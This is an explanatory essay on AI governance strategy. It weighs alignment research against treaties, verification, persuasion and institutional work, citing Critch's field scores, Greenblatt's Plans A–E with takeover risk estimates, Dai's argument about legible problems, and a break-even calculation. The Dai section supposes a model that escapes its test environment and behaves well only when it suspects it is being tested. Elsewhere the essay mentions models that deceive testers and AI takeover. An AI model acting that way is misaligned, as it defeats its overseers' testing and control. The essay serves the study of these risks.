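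The case for AI is strongest when people have to reach agreement. The Habermas Machine helped people who were willing to talk and had little at stake, but it hasn't been tested with rivals who could each gain by holding out. In *Worse Together*, agents with separate clients did badly until somebody gave them a shared order of priorities or a firm procedure. Countries would have to negotiate those priorities before their AIs could follow them, so people would still have to do the hardest part of reaching agreement.

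Enforcement depends on who has authority. Giving one agent responsibility for safety and the power to change other agents' work made AI teams safer, and blocking a bad action worked better than prohibiting it. Both ideas would suit a company or a government department. A treaty could also use barriers, such as limits built into the connections between chips, but a country would have to let someone else install them.

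AI's effect on how well people correct mistakes is harder to judge. Criticism improved the Habermas Machine's statements, and conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Companies improved their voting information within weeks of criticism. But staff who hand too much work to AI may lose the ability to notice mistakes. The effects that Hackenburg measured also faded within months, and if the effects of corrections fade as quickly, people will need to hear them more than once.

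### Why better tools can still fail

AI may not help a regulator if the companies it oversees use it too. Suppose a regulator can check 50 of the 100 safety reports that companies send it. If AI lets the companies write 1,000 reports and lets the regulator check 250, the share it checks falls from half to a quarter. In the race between two developers described earlier, a fine of about 9.5 would stop a developer from cheating on a careful rival if the cheating were certain to be caught. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about 38.

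Equal access to persuasive AI could have a similar result. Two campaigns using the same model may cancel each other out, even though both have paid for it and voters have heard twice as many arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the company supplying the model would gain power over both campaigns, because it can decide which positions its AI will argue for. They also see a possible benefit, since a small charity could afford advocacy that only rich organisations can buy today.

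Equal gains from AI do help when rivals' interests overlap. For example, honest AI advice can show two racing developers that both have underestimated how much harm a disaster would cause. An AI mediator that finds a deal both sides prefer is useful for the same reason. Funding tools that help rivals share information or check each other will therefore do more good than funding tools that help one side win an argument.

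Leaders can also ignore a good tool. At Anthropic, human reviewers whose job was to look for faults dismissed correct warnings from automated checks. A minister who dislikes an AI's forecast can dismiss it more easily, especially if acting on it would be expensive before an election. Nobody has to obey a group statement just because most of the group liked it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them, which also applies to an AI adviser.

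People are more likely to follow a rule that they helped to make, as with Maine's lobster fishers. An AI could design a better limit on AI training than any committee, but developers might obey it less if they had no part in writing it and the public had no way to question it. A government that wants to use AI to design rules should say beforehand who will take part, what it will do with the result, and how soon it will explain its decision if it rejects the result.

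## How the answer changes what to work on

Two people who agree that governments handle AI badly can still choose different careers because they disagree about how much difference one more person could make in policy. Someone who expects governments to stay bad might work on making AI systems safe, while someone who thinks bad government is the main obstacle to a good outcome might go into policy.

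How much work on an institution would improve its decisions matters more than how good the institution is now. Suppose a campaign for an AI law would cost the same in two legislatures. In one, it would raise the law's chance of passing from 5% to 10%. In the other, it would raise the chance only from 70% to 71%, because most members already support the law. The campaign does five times as much good in the worse legislature. But a law can also have a 5% chance because the members owe their seats to AI companies, and then the campaign might achieve nothing.

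American hospitals that ignored a checklist for preventing infections once seemed as unlikely to change as the funders of gain-of-function research, but the hospitals improved after a new law tied federal payments to their results. Anyone considering work on AI governance should therefore ask who could change the incentives, and whether anybody has seriously tried to persuade those people.

Optimism is ambiguous too. Someone who trusts institutions may conclude that they need no help, or that helping them pays off because they listen.

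### Critch's scores for research fields

In his 2020 post, Critch scored ten existing fields of AI research by how much a contribution to each would help humanity survive. He scored neglect separately, since a useful field may already have plenty of researchers. All the scores were out of ten, and he called them "entirely subjective".

| Field | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect he expected in 2030 |
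|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and companies responsible for their AI | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make an AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Turn many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Keep AI from treating people unfairly | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
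| Side-effect minimisation | Keep an AI from doing damage while it pursues a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of what an agent is and how it decides | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AIs to deal with one another | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keep an AI reliable when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teach an AI what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |

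Robustness and preference learning came last partly because companies need them to sell products and will pay for them anyway. Preference learning is also part of alignment research, which Critch feared would hasten the release of powerful systems and leave less time for treaties. He still thought some low-scoring fields were worth studying. He gave agent foundations 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest of any field on the list, because it makes researchers question their assumptions.

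The ranking depends heavily on what kind of disaster he expected. In 2021 he put the chance of a single AI system or group taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Someone who put it at 50% would rank preference learning much higher, at least if that research helps with more capable systems.

### What has happened to the fields since

Preference learning is the best test so far of Critch's worry about faster release. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how alignment researchers there developed the method and how their work contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from one more than 100 times larger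 that had learned only from examples. After ChatGPT's release, investors put many billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano, who worked on the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. He also thought that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that investment would have jumped more abruptly. The essay objects that alignment researchers used this kind of argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, until no part was left to slow progress, though it leaves open whether faster progress has been bad for the world. Alignment research did help make a product that sold, as Critch predicted. But ChatGPT also made many politicians pay attention to AI, so it's harder to say whether governments ended up with less time to prepare or just noticed sooner.

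Laws to hold AI companies accountable have developed faster than regulators' tools for checking on them. In 2020, Critch wrote that almost no public rules covered dangerous AI inside a private laboratory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists legal obligations for all five of the leading companies it compares. All five are subject to California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and four are also subject to at least part of the European Union's code of practice. But regulators learned of most of the 2026 break-ins from the companies, so they still lack good ways to find things out for themselves.

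Interpretability is less neglected than it was, as Critch expected, because leading companies now have their own teams. But inspectors can't yet use it to fully replace reading the reasoning that models write down. Social choice research has led to fairer town budgets and AI mediators, but rivals in the AI race have made little use of its methods.

Safety work as a whole is still small. Arb Research puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of the five companies, and under 1% at one of them. Michael Dickens (2026) estimates in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that research on making AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment. So the popularity of one method is a poor reason to think that alignment has enough people.

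### Greenblatt's plans

Critch's scores don't depend on how hard leaders will try, but the plans in Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) do. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which uses the same letters. Each plan assumes a level of political will, meaning how much cost and delay decision-makers will accept to reduce a risk. Political will gives a careful developer lead time, which it can use for safety work before others catch up.

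| Plan | Political will it assumes | Lead time | Work it calls for | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Large investment in safety and slow, controlled progress | 7% |
| B | The American government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort | Between A's and D's |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead | 2–9 months | Quick work on misalignment, then a handoff to AI that may be "janky" | Between A's and D's |
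| D | Little support, but a small team inside the company is trying | Little or none | Get safety research out of AI with limited computing power, and prepare a plausibly safe handoff | About 45% |
| E | Almost nobody in charge is trying | None | Raise political will | 75% |

A handoff means letting AI systems take over safety research and eventually other important decisions. People would have years to check whether the systems could be trusted with this under Plan A, but might have only a few months under Plan C. By July 2026 Greenblatt had raised his risk estimate for Plan A from 7% to about 19%, because the lower figure would require governments to carry out the plan almost perfectly.

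Greenblatt thinks safety work should mostly aim at Plans C and D, because they are fairly likely, leave a lot of risk to remove, and have people inside the company who would use the results. The odds Hamamoto reports from *AI 2040* support the same conclusion. If Plan D has a 37.5% chance of happening, the middle of the reported range, and a 75% risk of takeover, it contributes about 28 percentage points to the total risk. Plan A, with a 9% chance of happening and a 28% risk of takeover, contributes 2.5. A method that cut takeover risk by a tenth would remove 2.8 points from the total under Plan D and about 0.25 under Plan A.

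This reasoning can mislead if people treat political will as fixed. A method for Plan D helps in the situation researchers expect, but a successful campaign would change that situation. In July 2026, in comments that Zvi collected, Greenblatt wrote that Plan A was unlikely but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile, partly because a worse version would still help and could lead to a better one.

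Safety work inside a company also depends on institutions. A small safety team needs managers who will give it computing power, believe its warnings and delay a launch when it finds a problem.

### When solving a problem does harm

Greenblatt's plans treat safety research as helpful wherever somebody uses it. Wei Dai, the cryptographer who doubted in 2013 that a late scramble by elites would work, argued in 2025 that some safety research can do harm. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if they can't. His argument runs like this:

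1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem.
2. Researchers who solve a legible problem therefore bring the release forward.
3. Illegible problems don't delay a release, because leaders don't know about them.
4. Solving legible problems therefore leaves less time to deal with the illegible ones.

Suppose a company refuses to release a model until it stops breaking out of its test environment, and expects the repair to take a year. The model also behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, but the company's leaders don't know this. If extra researchers finish the repair in four months, the public gets the model eight months earlier, with the second fault still unfixed.

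Dai concluded that making an illegible problem legible, so that company leaders recognise it, is almost as good as solving it. He ranked this above trying to solve the problem directly, because a company probably won't adopt the solution to a problem it doesn't recognise. He also warned that a project can turn from helpful to harmful partway through. Once researchers have convinced leaders that a problem is real, solving it removes a reason to delay deployment, and other problems that leaders don't recognise may remain.

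Some current worries may be of this kind. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Reed (2026) that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that he sees no compelling evidence they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. A chief executive who sees a plan work on today's models gets little sign that it might fail on superhuman ones.

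The simplest reply to Dai is that leaders will release the AI anyway. A company with rivals close behind might release its AI even if researchers showed it a 20% chance of catastrophe. In that case, solving a legible problem makes the AI safer without changing the release date. But if leaders ignore dangers they can see, showing them hidden ones won't slow them down either, so Dai's preferred work loses much of its value.

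The events of 2026 partly support both sides. When OpenAI held back Astra over its hacking ability, its leaders were responding to a problem they could see, and specifying safeguards cleared the way for release. However, OpenAI's general pauses lasted only days or weeks. If legible problems delay companies that briefly, solving one early can't speed up release by much, and the harm Dai describes is real but small. That harm would be much larger if governments made companies wait until they had solved such problems.

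Dai anticipated another reply, which he associated with Christiano, that working on visible problems may be the only way to make progress on some hidden ones. For example, researchers might align today's models to learn how to align much stronger ones. Dai would respond by asking whether other hidden problems were safer to work on. Another critic distrusted Dai's kind of argument, since people could object to almost any improvement by predicting that others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the critic's reasoning would also excuse research that makes AI more powerful.

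### A break-even calculation

A simple example with mostly invented inputs can help compare technical work with work on institutions. Suppose only Greenblatt's Plans A and E are possible, and A has a 10% chance of happening. With his takeover risks of 7% under A and 75% under E, the overall risk is 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 75% = 68.2%.

A technical programme cuts the risk under Plan E by 3 points, from 75% to 72%. Since Plan E has a 90% probability, the overall risk falls by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. Work on institutions instead makes Plan A more likely. Each point of probability that moves from E to A replaces a 75% risk with a 7% one, which removes 0.68 points of overall risk. To match the technical programme, institutional work has to raise the probability of Plan A by 2.7 / 0.68, or about 4 points, from 10% to 14%.

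In general:

break-even rise in A's probability = (1 − probability of A) × points cut under E ÷ gap in risk between E and A, with the probability and the gap written as fractions

| Inputs | Rise in A's probability needed to match the technical programme |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.0 points |
| A has a 3% chance instead of 10% | 4.3 points |
| A has a 20% chance | 3.5 points |
| The programme cuts E's risk by 1 point instead of 3 | 1.3 points |
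| The programme cuts E's risk by 10 points | 13.2 points |
| Takeover risk under A is 28%, Lifland's estimate | 5.7 points |
| The two worlds are A at 19% risk and D at 45% | 10.4 points |

Changing the odds of Plan A from 3% to 20% hardly affects the comparison between institutional and technical work. Someone who thinks institutions are nearly hopeless and someone who gives them a fair chance should therefore reach almost the same result, unless they also disagree about how far a campaign could shift the odds. The size of the technical gain and the gap between the two worlds matter much more than the starting odds. Under Greenblatt's newer figures, with Plan D as the alternative, institutional work has to achieve more than twice as much to break even.

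Believing that AI is much safer doesn't automatically favour either kind of work. Suppose the risk is 10% under E and 2% under A, and the programme removes the same share of E's risk as before, which is now about 0.4 points. The break-even rise is then 4.5 points. Both kinds of work are less valuable under these beliefs, so a funder who holds them might prefer to spend the money on something else.

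The calculation is misleading in several ways, mostly because it leaves out the plans between A and E. A campaign that never wins a treaty might still persuade a careless company to set up a small safety team. If moving from E to D cuts the risk from 75% to 45%, shifting 9 points of probability from E to D lowers the overall risk by the same 2.7 points. Under Plan E, hardly anyone in charge is trying to reduce the risk, so the technical programme's discoveries may go unused. Its 3-point gain is more believable under C or D.

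Technical research and campaigning affect each other. If the technical programme reassures politicians and makes Plan A less likely, it loses some of its benefit, and a drop of just over 4 percentage points would cancel the benefit entirely. Research can also help a campaign, for example by giving inspectors a way to check a data centre or by showing officials a model that deceives its testers. Campaigns can backfire too. One that is equally likely to raise Plan A's probability by 8 points or lower it by 2 would raise it by 3 on average, which isn't enough to match the programme.

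The 4-point and 3-point figures leave out costs. If the technical programme costs $300 million and a $100 million campaign raises A's chance by 2 points, the campaign removes about 1.4 points of risk per $100 million and the programme about 0.9. Nobody has measured these costs, so a funder would have to guess them, and the guess would probably matter more than any estimate of how likely Plan A is.

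### The problems that alignment would leave

Avoiding takeover also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In estimates that Hamamoto reports, Lifland gives Plan A, if it goes ahead, a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. This leaves about a 30% chance that people avoid a takeover but end up with a disappointing future.

Michael Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, argues that researchers can't remove these remaining dangers by studying them one at a time. The problems he has in mind include gradual disempowerment, malicious rulers, the treatment of animals and of AI systems that might have feelings, and serious moral mistakes. Some resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and he doesn't expect meaningful progress in the next ten, so research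 would come too late if transformative AI arrived within a decade. Most research also addresses just one of the problems, while getting any of them badly wrong could ruin the future. The same essay appeared as *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, and it considers four other approaches:

- Researchers could look for work that helps with all the problems at once. This is useful for a while, but at some point people have to choose a strategy and act on it.
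- Governments could pause AI until people know what to do. Companies are at least working on alignment, while they mostly ignore the other problems, which makes the case for a pause stronger here. But many people don't care about animals or AI welfare, and more time might not change that.
- Developers could build human-level AI, stop there, and use it to help with the philosophy. This still needs a pause, and AI will probably get good at AI research before it gets good at philosophy.
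- Researchers could try to build a superintelligence that works out what is right and then does it. Dickens knew of nobody doing this full-time, and even experts can't reliably judge the best philosophy, so training an AI to surpass it would be hard.

Dickens thinks a pause is the best of these, though he doubts it is achievable and isn't sure it would help. On his view, people with unusual worries return to ordinary questions about treaties and governments.

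One reader objected that most of the problems on the list look soluble. The reader argued that getting AI to care about animals, for example, is more a matter of governance than of philosophy, and that a superintelligence aligned to a broad consensus could prevent the use of AI in war. The reader accepted that gradual disempowerment was hard and would take campaigns. Another reader thought a properly aligned superintelligence would probably solve everything else itself. Dickens replied that almost all alignment research aims at an AI that does what people want, which is different from one that behaves ethically. If he is right, an aligned AI would serve its users' aims whether or not they were good, so institutions would still have to decide whose aims it served.

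### The five views and the work they favour

The ratings below are judgements about how useful extra work would be if each view were true. People who share a view still disagree. For example, the MIRI researchers and the defenders of a pivotal act disagree about alignment.

| If this view is true | Alignment research | Treaties and verification | Tools for collective decisions | Persuasion | Preserving human influence |
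|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions are stuck in bad equilibria | High, unless it will come too late | High, if someone can enforce a deal | Medium, where rivals lack only trust | Medium, since people in a trap may already know it | Low until the race slows |
| Governments can agree to slow AI down | High, to make use of the time | High | High, to check compliance | High, because the will is missing | Medium, to restrain the governments in charge |
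| Institutions will adapt | Low, since ordinary safeguards do much of the job | Low for a halt, medium for inspections | Medium, to help overstretched regulators | Medium, to win money for resilience | Medium, by keeping skilled staff |
| Institutions need new technical tools | Low, if it mainly hastens release | High, especially verification | High | Medium, since a rule that works is easier to defend | High |
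| Institutions will stop serving people | Medium, since an obedient AI may obey only the powerful | Medium, since a deal buys time but concentrates control | Low, unless citizens get the tools too | High, while governments still need people | High |
| **Part worth doing under most views** | Finding dangers that leaders can't yet see | Ways to inspect data centres without exposing secrets | Tools that help rivals check each other | Explaining specific dangers to officials before a crisis | Keeping people able to work without AI |

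Verification has the broadest support. MIRI's treaty and Plan A both need it, and a government that wants neither could use the same methods to audit its own companies. AI company staff, whom verification would bind, asked for something similar in a 2026 letter calling for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, printed the letter in his newsletter, and its signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo wants people who understand hardware to build and test monitoring devices, kits that stop a data centre from training new models, and audits that protect privacy. He estimates that the equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Anyone who expects governments to abuse their power should still care who controls the devices.

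Looking for hidden dangers can delay a release under Dai's argument, and under Greenblatt's Plan D it helps a small team decide what to fix first. Narayanan and Kapoor also want independent testing, although they expect much less from alignment. Looking for dangers achieves least if leaders see them and carry on, in which case persuasion and penalties are also needed.

The answer affects the value of alignment research more than that of any other work. A researcher who trusts institutions to adapt may reasonably leave alignment to companies, while one who expects a race to superintelligence may think it matters most. Even people who are hopeful about alignment often think it needs support from policy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Stuart Russell, a leading professor of AI, thinks people could build safe, aligned AI but won't do so without regulation. On his view,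 young researchers who go into alignment are relying on other people to work on policy.

Persuasion may become more valuable relative to research over time. AI is already speeding up research, but officials still hear arguments, come to trust the people making them and discuss them with colleagues at human speed. In the persuasion experiments, the effect of a single conversation had mostly faded within a year, so a campaign that meets each minister once will probably achieve little. Funders should therefore think about paying the same people to do this work for years.

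The table also leaves out what each person is good at. A chip designer may do more good on verification than on alignment even if she thinks alignment is the higher priority, because few people can build a monitoring device that a rival government can't secretly disable. A diplomat who shares her beliefs should probably spend his time talking to the governments that would have to install it.
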